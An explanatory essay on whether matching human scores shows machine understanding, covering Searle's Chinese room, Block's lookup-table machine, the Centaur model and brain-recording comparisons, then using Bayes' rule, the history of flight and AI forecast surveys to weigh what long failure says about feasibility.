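In 2017 Microsoft's speech recogniser equalled IBM's best human transcriber on one collection of telephone calls. The equal scores don't show whether the program would do as well on other recordings, make the same kinds of mistake as a person, or work anything like a listener's brain. Some philosophers think a machine could meet all three conditions and still not understand any of the words, while others think it would understand them if its responses matched a brain's closely enough.

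### Searle's Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Most people would say he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's program could give such answers because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story.

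Searle imagines doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back. He can recognise the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story about a hamburger and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand the story.

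The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A program works on symbols by their form alone, which philosophers call syntax.
2. Understanding a story requires knowing what its words mean, which they call semantics.
3. In the room, Searle carries out every step of the program without learning what any Chinese word means.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle rejects the view that running the right program is sufficient for understanding, whatever runs it. He doesn't conclude that understanding needs neurons. He regards the brain as a machine and allows that Martians made of different stuff might understand things too. He thinks only research can answer that question, just as only research can show whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry other than chlorophyll's.

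### The replies, and Searle's answers

According to the systems reply, Searle is one part of the room, and the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. A defender can say that Searle's head would then hold two systems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the only reason to think the second system understands anything is that its answers are right, and that the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

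Searle is correct that the reply doesn't prove that the system understands. But he also needs to defend his step from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing the man carries out understands". The scale of the task also makes intuitions about it unreliable. A language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations to produce one word or piece of a word. At one operation a second, Searle would need about 4,400 years to do the same.

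The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols are connected to real hamburgers. Searle points out that this concedes symbols alone are not enough. He also imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some that he hands out move the legs. He knows neither fact and understands no more than before. This answer again infers that the system doesn't understand because the man doesn't. It also gives little weight to the connection between symbols and objects, which many philosophers consider part of what gives words their meaning.

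In the brain simulator reply, a program copies the sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the program with water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse and a man turns the valves according to written instructions. The system produces answers in Chinese, but Searle thinks neither the man nor the pipes understand them, because the pipes copy the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding. If he is right, a faithful copy of a brain could explain a joke in Chinese or correct a bad translation without understanding either, and it would behave exactly as it would if it did understand.

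Others ask how Searle knows any other person understands Chinese, if not from their behaviour. He answers that the dispute is about what understanding is, not how to detect it.

### What the man in the room can do

Searle stipulates that the answers from the Chinese room are perfect, so his argument can't show that a program will fail at any task. He says his desk adding machine has the capacity to calculate, though it understands nothing. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he also grants that a computer can simulate the brain's operations.

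His conclusion is therefore about understanding in the sense of grasping what symbols mean. If "understanding a story" means performing a cognitive function, such as answering questions about the story and noticing errors in a summary of it, then the room performs that function. If it means something more, the room may lack it, but no performance test could detect the difference.

### Block's table machine

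Searle's room at least runs a program that works out its answers. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine that does almost no working out:

1. Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies all make sense.
2. A person types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
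3. The person types another sentence, C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on.

The machine could chat sensibly for an hour about anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun beforehand. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and so makes brilliant moves that the grandmasters thought of.

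Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He rules out only certain processes, such as looking up every reply, and doesn't require the process to be the one people use. He says it would be chauvinistic to call Martians unintelligent merely because their minds worked differently from ours.

The obvious objection is the size of the table. Suppose that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then

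(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

That is a fair reply, but the table's size matters when judging real machines. A language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, stored in two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, or about 10¹² bits, so it can hold at most a vanishingly small fraction of Block's table. If it replies sensibly to sentences nobody has typed before, it must be using some more general method, though not necessarily a human one. Passing a short or predictable test is weaker evidence because stored answers might be enough, as with the AI models that could reproduce published solutions to programming problems. Block suggests that even a smaller table with a few added tricks might converse as well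 as most people do, since people get bored and ramble.

### Pelczar's view that inputs and outputs are enough

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Michael Pelczar (2026) imagines replacing a person's brain with a computer that looks up each pattern of sensory signals in an enormous set of spreadsheets. The matching entry specifies which signals to send to the muscles and which spreadsheet to open next, so earlier events affect later responses. Pelczar holds that this device would have the same beliefs, desires and intelligence as the brain it replaced, a conclusion that Block finds absurd.

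One of his arguments comes from evolution:

1. The main properties that brains evolved to have are cognitive ones, such as intelligence and memory.
2. The main properties that brains evolved to have are also those that make bodies behave in advantageous ways.
3. The properties that make bodies behave in these ways are the brain's inputs and outputs, meaning how the signals it sends depend on the signals it receives.
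4. So cognitive properties are input-output properties.

Pelczar acknowledges that a critic could reject the first premise and hold that thinking depends as much on how a brain does its job as on whether it does it. He asks such critics to say which internal features thinking needs, and argues against several candidates. He answers the objection that the spreadsheets are too inefficient to count as thinking by pointing out that warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to control their temperature, but still control it. In a case like Searle's, where one person's brain is a component of a larger system, he counts two thinkers, and says the larger one can know Chinese even though the one inside it does not.

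The first premise seems the weak point. Natural selection favoured memory because of its effects on behaviour, but it doesn't follow that memory is nothing more than a pattern of inputs and outputs. A polar bear's fur evolved because it keeps the bear warm, but fur is not the same thing as keeping warm.

Pelczar's standard is also much stricter than an equal test score. The device has to match the brain at the surface where signals enter and leave, for every input it might receive, not just the ones tested. For example, an atheist playing a believer on stage speaks a believer's lines but answers differently after the play. Pelczar doesn't think anyone can yet judge whether existing language models have beliefs or intelligence.

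He and Block disagree about a machine that both accept would be absurdly large. In machines that people can build, researchers can look for differences that a score does not show.

### Centaur, a model of human choices

Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, is an ambitious recent attempt to match people across many tasks. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a dataset called Psych-101. This dataset contains 160 psychology experiments written out in words, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Centaur had to predict each choice from the instructions and what the person had done so far.

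The team scored a model by the probability p that it had given to each choice a person actually made, averaging over N choices:

score = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score is better, and guessing evenly between two options scores 0.69. On people left out of the training data, Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments 0.56. A score of 0.44 means the model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, and 0.56 means about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

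Centaur also did well when the team changed the conditions. Psych-101 includes a game about spaceships that search for treasure, and Centaur could predict how people played a version with magic carpets. Its prediction error was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for the specialised model. When it made its own choices in a gambling task, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In a study of economic games, Centaur, like the human participants, was worse at predicting an artificial player's responses than people's. Its accuracy was 35% for the artificial player and 64% for people.

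Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, retested Centaur on the four tasks where it had fitted people best, but removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. In both cases Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they left only the list of past choices, it still did better on two. They concluded that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns in the data.

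Ignoring the false instruction was sensible, because Centaur had to predict what a person did next and the record showed the person pressing other keys. That test therefore counts less against Centaur than the result with only past choices. Centaur also did significantly worse in every altered condition than with the original text, so it was making some use of the missing information. But people's habits of repeating or switching are evidently enough for a program to beat a good psychological model without any description of the task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise warns that hidden regularities in the dataset may contribute to Centaur's success.

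Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur on abilities in which people have well-known limits. According to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven, and could be prompted to give reaction times of a thousandth of a second. Bowers compared Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which show the same time but work differently inside.

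In one experiment that Binz and colleagues analyzed, for example, people chose between two products using expert ratings. With Centaur's help, the team devised a short formula that combined two rules of thumb, counting the good ratings and trusting the best expert. The formula predicted people's choices as well as Centaur did, scoring 71.7 to Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better. Since a short formula and a network of 70 billion numbers scored almost the same, it is impossible to tell from the scores which of them, if either, works as people do.

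### Comparing models with brain recordings

Researchers also compare activity inside a language model with activity in the brain. People read sentences in a scanner that measures blood flow, a rough sign of how active the neurons are. The researchers give the model the same sentences, record the numbers in one of its layers, and fit an equation that predicts the scans from those numbers. They then test the equation on sentences that weren't used to fit it. A high correlation between the predictions and the scans suggests that the model and the brain represent some of the same information.

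Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models in this way and reported that the best could predict nearly all of the explainable variation in people's responses to sentences. Explainable variation excludes noise in the scans, so it can be much smaller than the total variation. If noise limited even a perfect model to a correlation of 0.3, that model would account for only 9% of the total variation (0.3²).

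Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data and found simpler explanations for much of the match. Earlier researchers had divided the sentences at random between fitting and testing, so many test scans were taken just before or after scans used for fitting. Scans taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading, and with this division, a measure of closeness in time alone predicted the scans better than the language models did. Untrained models had also scored surprisingly well, but they added nothing to predictions based on sentence length and position in the passage. With a fairer division, those two features and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of what a trained model could predict, and only a small part depended on context.

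Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2024) provided stronger evidence of a connection between language models and the brain. They used a model to pick new sentences predicted to strongly raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas, and the sentences did so in new participants. The model's numbers therefore capture something that affects activity in those areas, but the result doesn't show that the model and the brain get from one word to the next by the same steps.

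Training a model on human choices made little difference to how well it matched brain activity during reading. Binz and colleagues used scans of five people who had each read 1,000 sentences, mainly to check that fine-tuning had not worsened the match. Fine-tuning raised the correlation by about 0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0002 to 0.013, and no single layer of the model showed a clear improvement.

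### Equal scores, different mistakes

Two systems can each get 90% of a test right and fail on different questions. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2020) measured this for programs that label pictures, using a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pictures. The statistic κ measures agreement beyond this chance level. If each system gets 10 pictures out of 100 wrong and 8 of those are the same pictures, they agree on 96% and κ is 0.78. If only 1 is the same, they agree on 82% and κ is 0. Geirhos and colleagues found that image networks agreed closely with one another but agreed with people little more often than chance would predict.

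An earlier experiment by Geirhos's group (2019) suggests one reason. The team made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named either the shape or the surface, they chose the shape about 96% of the time, while a standard network did so only 22% of the time. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, argued more broadly that such networks account for almost none of psychology's findings about how people see. On shape, at least, the gap has narrowed. In 2023 a much larger network from Google chose the shape 87% of the time, so the earlier networks' preference for surfaces came from their design and training, not from a limit on what silicon can do.

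Similar mistakes don't prove that two systems work alike. Microsoft's speech recogniser used stored probabilities and had no ears, yet people at a conference could hardly tell its errors from a human transcriber's.

### A test with four levels

A reader who meets a claim that a machine has matched people can ask how far the match goes:

1. Does the machine get the same result? Centaur and the short formula both predicted people's choices between products.
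2. Does it get the same result under changed conditions? Centaur coped with magic carpets, whereas the best models on *Humanity's First Exam* did worse when they had to be right on every variant of a question.
3. Does it make the same kinds of error? A person forgets most of a list of 256 digits, and Centaur does not.
4. Does it go through the same internal steps? Brain recordings provide some evidence, but a machine could match them because both it and the brain respond to something as simple as the length of a sentence.

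The level a machine must reach depends on what is claimed about it. It must reach the fourth to explain how people think, and so must a copy of a brain to count as an emulation. A model of human memory that includes its lapses must reach at least the third. The test doesn't measure what Searle means by understanding. His water pipes could pass at every level, at least if the fourth compares only the pattern of the steps, and he would still deny that they understood.

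The claim that a brain is not necessary for an ability requires only the first two levels. A device without neurons has to get the result and keep getting it across the range of conditions that people have in mind when they name the ability. For speech recognition, that range includes clear recordings, noisy rooms and unfamiliar accents. The device doesn't have to make human mistakes or follow human steps unless these are part of what the ability's name means.

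## What do decades of slow progress show about whether something can be done?

Engineers worked on walking and speech recognition for decades before machines did either well, and during that time many people concluded that machines never would. A long run of failures is some evidence that a task is impossible. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how likely engineers were to succeed in those years if the task was possible.

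### Weighing failure with Bayes' rule

Bayes' theorem, which underlies the choice between "stuffy nose" and "stuff he knows", can also weigh a record of failure. Let s be the chance that people would have solved a task by now if it is possible. An impossible task is certain to remain unsolved, while a possible one remains unsolved with probability 1 − s. So

P(impossible given failure) = P(impossible) / [P(impossible) + P(possible) × (1 − s)].

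Suppose someone thinks a task has a 50% chance of being impossible, and fifty years of work then fail to solve it. If a possible task had a 30% chance of being solved in that time, the probability that the task is impossible rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7), or 59%. If a possible task had an 80% chance, it rises to 83%. The table also covers more extreme values of s and a person who starts at 10%.

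| Chance of success by now if the task is possible | "Impossible", starting from 50% | "Impossible", starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 10% |
| 30% | 59% | 14% |
| 80% | 83% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 92% |

Fifty years of failure can therefore be nearly conclusive evidence that something can't be done, or almost no evidence at all. Much of the early work on machine vision and speech probably belongs near the top of the table, because computers then were far too slow for the methods that eventually worked.

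It also matters whether people were getting closer. Suppose that errors fall steadily in 60% of failed attempts at possible tasks, but in only 20% of failed attempts at impossible ones. In the example with a 30% chance of success, fifty years of failure with steadily falling errors gives

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 32%,

so "impossible" is now less likely than it was at the start. If errors had not fallen, the figure would be 74%. Speech recognition was in roughly that position when *Rest in Peas* declared it dead in 2010, a year before deep neural networks sharply reduced its errors. A plateau may show only that one method has reached its limit.

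For the same reason, a claim that something is impossible should specify what that something is. Decades of trouble with hand-written rules were good evidence that they would not produce a general speech recogniser, but much weaker evidence that no device without neurons could recognise speech, because engineers had tried only a few of the possible methods, on slow machines.

### Why perpetual motion is different

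Since at least the twelfth century, inventors have proposed wheels that would turn forever. In a typical design, hinged weights swing outwards on the descending side, so that each is further from the axle and turns the wheel more strongly than a weight on the rising side. But fewer weights hang on the descending side at any moment, so the two sides balance.

Because energy is conserved, no arrangement of the weights can keep the wheel turning. A 1-kilogram weight releases 9.81 joules when it falls a metre and needs the same amount to get back up, whatever path it takes. Friction uses some energy on every turn, so the wheel slows down and stops.

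The Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining perpetual motion machines in 1775, about seventy years before physicists established conservation of energy as a general law. The Academy was right, but before the law, a new inventor could still say that everyone else had used the wrong design. The law made the case against these machines much stronger because it also rules out designs that nobody has tried.

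Nobody has found a comparable law against thinking machines. Lucas and Penrose tried to derive one from Gödel's theorem but did not succeed. Without such a law, the case for impossibility depends much more on the record of failures, and therefore on s.

### Flight before 1903

Lord Kelvin, an eminent nineteenth-century physicist, wrote in 1896 that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any form of flight except ballooning. On 9 October 1903, after a piloted aircraft built by Samuel Langley crashed into the Potomac, the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years. Ten weeks later, Wilbur and Orville Wright made four powered flights in North Carolina, the longest of which lasted 59 seconds and covered 260 metres. Wilbur later admitted that in 1901 he had told his brother people would not fly for fifty years.

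The astronomer Simon Newcomb had a better argument than most doubters. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine gives it four times the wing area but eight times the weight, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much. A machine big enough to carry a person therefore seemed likely to be too heavy to fly.

The geometry is correct, but lift depends on speed as well as area:

lift = ½ρv²SC,

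where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the wing area and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. With four times the area, the larger machine can lift eight times the weight if it flies √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. It needs a more powerful engine to do so, which had been a serious obstacle when the only engines were heavy steam engines. By 1903 the Wrights could build a light petrol engine. Newcomb had identified a real difficulty, but it amounted to impossibility only if speed and engines stayed the same.

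Anyone in 1900 who weighed the failed attempts at flight should also have considered the partial successes. Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides in the 1890s, and one of Langley's unpiloted steam-driven models had flown about a kilometre in 1896. Centuries of jumps from towers with feathered wings added little to the case against flight, because they had almost no chance of working even though flight was possible.

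The Wrights' aeroplane resembled a bird in that its wings were curved and the pilot kept it level by twisting them. Wilbur wrote in 1900 that he had seen buzzards recover their balance by twisting their wing tips. But Orville said decades later that he could think of nothing the brothers had first learned from birds. In his account, they worked out a principle and then looked to see whether birds used it.

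A bird's flapping wings provide both lift and thrust, while the Wrights used fixed wings for lift and propellers for thrust, a division that George Cayley had proposed about a century earlier. They chose their wing shapes with the help of a wind tunnel, in which they tested about 200 small models. Birds and aeroplanes share the principles of lift and control, but feathers, muscles and flapping are only one way of using them.

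### Simon, Minsky and Dreyfus

Early enthusiasts for artificial intelligence made the opposite mistake to Kelvin's. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky were both founders of the field. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. When Simon's deadline passed in 1985, computers could barely transcribe speech. Even in late 2026, the best models did not meet Epoch AI's standard for the work of its own staff.

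Forecasts like these can make later failure look more significant than it is, because a missed deadline can reflect a bad forecast as well as the difficulty of the task. Suppose someone began with a 50% probability that the goal was impossible, and took Simon to mean that s, the chance of success by 1985 if the goal was possible, was 95%. After the deadline passed, they should have raised their probability that the goal was impossible to about 95%. The better conclusion was that Simon had greatly overestimated s.

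The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known critic of these forecasts. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people understand language, recognise patterns and play chess without following explicit rules. A chess player notices a promising area of the board before calculating any moves, and a listener picks the right meaning of a word from the situation. He doubted that programs following rules could do the same.

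Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him, though he protested that he had only described the programs of 1965. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by examining about 200 million positions a second, which showed that a program could win without seeing the board as a person does. Dreyfus was closer to the truth about language and pattern recognition, where progress with handwritten rules did stall.

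Dreyfus also warned that a first step need not lead to the goal. A person who climbs a tree is closer to the moon, but nobody can reach the moon by climbing taller trees. This is a good objection to extrapolating from an early success. It also qualifies the point about falling errors, since an error rate may fall for years and then level off well short of human performance. However, the warning concerns the method. People did reach the moon, by rocket, so the failure of one method doesn't show that the goal is impossible.

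John Pierce's 1969 letter on speech recognition has held up better than most of these forecasts, since general-purpose recognition took more than forty years.

### What AI researchers expected

People often remember forecasts because they were spectacularly wrong. A fairer test is to ask many researchers about a fixed list of tasks and wait to see whether they were right. Katja Grace and colleagues have run such a survey three times with nearly the same questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first, a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The later surveys received 738 responses in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

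The surveys counted a task as feasible once a well-funded laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. Some respondents gave the date by which a task would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and others gave the chance that it would be feasible by a certain date. The table shows the median forecasts for three tasks, in years after each survey.

| Task | 2016, both kinds of question | 2016, people asked for a date | 2022, people asked for a date |
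|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Transcribing speech | 7.8 | 10 | 5 |
| Running 5 kilometres | 11.8 | 10 | 10 |

The exact wording makes a large difference to whether a forecast came true.

The running task required a two-legged robot to "beat the fastest human runners" in a 5-kilometre race through city streets. The combined 2016 forecast was for early 2028, and the 2022 forecast was for 2032. Nobody has held exactly this race. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robot in China breaks human world record for half-marathon* (2026) reports that robots and amateur human runners ran the same route in separate lanes at the Beijing half-marathon in April 2026. But at the winning robot's average pace, 5 kilometres takes just under 12 minutes, faster than the 12 minutes 35 seconds that Joshua Cheptegei ran on a track in 2020. The task is therefore almost certainly feasible already,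 and both forecasts were too late. By the survey's definition, it may have been feasible in spring 2025, when robots were still much slower than people, because a company solved it within about a year.

The transcription task required a machine to handle "a variety of accents in a noisy environment" as well as "a typical human". In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander counts this as achieved in 2022, when OpenAI released Whisper, but his summary of the task leaves out the noise. Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also counted it as achieved by early 2023, reasoning that Whisper came close to professional transcribers and that a typical person is worse than a professional. His conclusion is plausible for one speaker near a microphone but doubtful for several people talking across a room, where the best systems still made many errors in 2024.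 Settling the question would require ordinary listeners to transcribe the same recordings. The 2016 forecast of early 2024 may have been about right for the easier reading of the task and too early for the harder one.

For laundry, the requirement was to "fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Alexander paraphrases this as folding as well as the best humans, which is a higher standard. In 2010 a robot at Berkeley could fold towels it had not seen before, but it took about 24 minutes per towel. Later robots are much faster, but a video of one folding shirts doesn't show that it could keep up with shop staff on a pile of unfamiliar clothes. The date forecast in 2016 was about the beginning of 2022, and almost five years after that date no robot had clearly met the standard in a public test.

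The researchers were therefore too pessimistic about running, too optimistic about laundry, and perhaps roughly right about transcription. Only about 30 people answered each of these questions in 2016, so the medians are imprecise.

### Is there any skill in these forecasts?

Levermore scored all 32 tasks from the 2016 survey in February 2023. He judged that 10 had happened, close to the 9 or so that the researchers' probabilities implied. He also calculated their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. When Levermore shuffled their dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that they had some idea of which tasks would come first.

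The forecasts in the 2022 survey were much less accurate. Alexander found that machines had achieved nine tasks earlier than the median forecast, and eight of those before the start of the researchers' 90% range. Some had been achieved before the survey. A program called Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 didn't expect a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. Alexander's judges also decided that ChatGPT, released a few months after the survey, had achieved five tasks that respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

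Alexander suspects that many respondents chose an interval that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the year. The table fits this suspicion. In both 2016 and 2022, respondents put laundry about five years away and the 5-kilometre race ten years away. Forecasts made this way are accurate only if progress happens to match the chosen interval.

The answers also depended on how the question was worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect machines to be capable of every occupation until 2116. Since an occupation consists largely of tasks, it is hard to see how both dates could be right.

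Researchers' largest error was about mathematics. In 2016 they expected machines to fold laundry almost 38 years before machines could routinely produce theorems for the top journals. Even in 2023 researchers thought solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years away. AI settled several famous problems within three years. Some of those results may have involved more human help than the survey's wording allowed, but that would hardly explain an error of more than two decades.

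Shorter-term forecasts can be more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions of scores on tests of AI research were mostly accurate. Those forecasters were predicting scores on existing tests about a year ahead, and could extrapolate from recent results. Estimating s for a fifty-year effort is much harder, so anyone who uses Bayes' rule in this way should try a wide range of values.

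### Do brains show that it can be done?

A different argument is based on the existence of brains rather than the record of engineering. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes a version from Hans Moravec, who compared intelligence to flight. Long before people could fly, birds, bats and insects showed that something heavier than air could do so, and animals likewise show that matter can be intelligent.

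The existence of brains is a good reason to treat thinking differently from perpetual motion. Nature contains no machine that runs forever without fuel, since even animals have to eat, but it contains billions of physical objects that reason and converse. If brains do this by physical means, then it is possible for a physical system to do it.

A brain proves that one arrangement of living cells can think, but not that silicon could. Similarly, a pigeon proves only that one arrangement of muscle and feathers can fly.

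A natural example also doesn't show how long it will take to build a machine that does the same thing. People had watched birds for their entire history before they built an aeroplane. A bacterium can build a complete copy of itself from simple chemicals in about 20 minutes, and engineers still haven't built a metal machine that does anything comparable. In Bayes' rule, a natural example lowers the starting probability that the task is impossible, perhaps from 50% to 10%, but gives little information about s.

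### Would evolution have succeeded anywhere?

Chalmers's argument from evolution, which Moravec also made, concerns difficulty as well as possibility: a problem that a process without foresight could solve can't be extremely hard. Shulman and Bostrom examine the step from "evolution did it" to "it was not hard for evolution". They compare two possibilities:

1. Intelligence is easy to evolve, and human-level intelligence appears on most planets that have life.
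2. Intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Under either hypothesis, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, because the other planets have nobody to ask it. So evolution's success here does not, by itself, favor the first hypothesis.

Whether a person's own existence counts as further evidence is disputed. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with a coin toss that creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. On one view, each person should reason as if picked at random from those who exist, so one of them who knows only this set-up should give heads and tails equal chances. On another view, called the self-indication assumption, a person's existence favours hypotheses with more people, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads.

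Applied to planets, the self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours easy evolution, because easy evolution produces far more observers. That would rescue the argument, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that the assumption would also force anyone who gave even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. It therefore seems unwise to use the assumption to settle a question about biology.

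Other evidence avoids the problem. People could not ask the question if their ancestors had never evolved nervous systems, but they could still ask it if bats had never evolved echolocation. Suppose echolocation evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. Finding it on Earth then makes the second 100 times as likely as the first. Intelligence in octopuses and crows is also useful evidence, because humans could have existed without it.

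That evidence doesn't show that every step towards human intelligence was easy. Octopuses, crows and people all descend from an animal that already had a simple nervous system, and evolving that nervous system may have taken extraordinary luck. The steps from a crow's abilities to a person's may also be hard. No other living species has human-level intelligence, though people may have prevented rivals from evolving by taking over the planet. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, and so gives some support to the view that human-level AI is possible, but that intelligence may still have been very hard to evolve.

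Even if evolution was easy, repeating it on a computer might not be. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons between them. If one simple model neuron takes 1,000 operations a second, running a billion years of evolution in a single year would take

10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations a second.

The supercomputer Frontier, at about 10¹⁸ operations per second, falls short by a factor of about 10¹⁹. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting only for intelligence, since evolution also selected for immune systems and many other traits, but nobody knows how large the reduction would be.

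Engineers don't have to repeat evolution, however. They can study existing brains, train programs on what people have written, or find methods that played no part in evolution. This weakens any argument from how easily intelligence evolved to how easily engineers can build it. Engineers can study brains even if intelligence evolved by luck, and they could still find it hard to build by different methods even if it evolved easily.

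### The problems missing from the list

Walking robots and speech recognisers show that decades of failure can end in success, but they can't show how often that happens, because both examples were chosen after they had succeeded. Optimists often answer a claim of impossibility with a list of things people once thought impossible, such as flight, world-class chess and speech recognition, and such a list has the same limitation because it contains only successes. Suppose experts in 1950 had called 100 tasks impossible and people had since achieved 20 of them. A list of those 20 would look like proof that experts are always wrong, although they would still have been right so far about the other 80.

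A list of failed promises is misleading in the opposite way. Simon's forecast is famous because it was wrong, and few people quote the engineers who promised a modest improvement and delivered it. People can also miss many deadlines for a task that turns out to be possible, so missed deadlines accumulate faster than answers about whether a task can be done.

A list drawn up in advance reduces both problems. When Levermore scored the 2016 survey, he had to count the 22 tasks that machines had not achieved as well as the 10 they had. One of the 22 was playing new levels of the video game Angry Birds better than the best people, which researchers had expected within about three years. An optimist picking examples in 2023 would probably have left it out. The list was still not a random sample of human abilities, since the organisers chose tasks that seemed interesting in 2016. But it gives some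 idea of how often machines achieve what researchers think they can and how long it takes, both of which are needed to estimate s.
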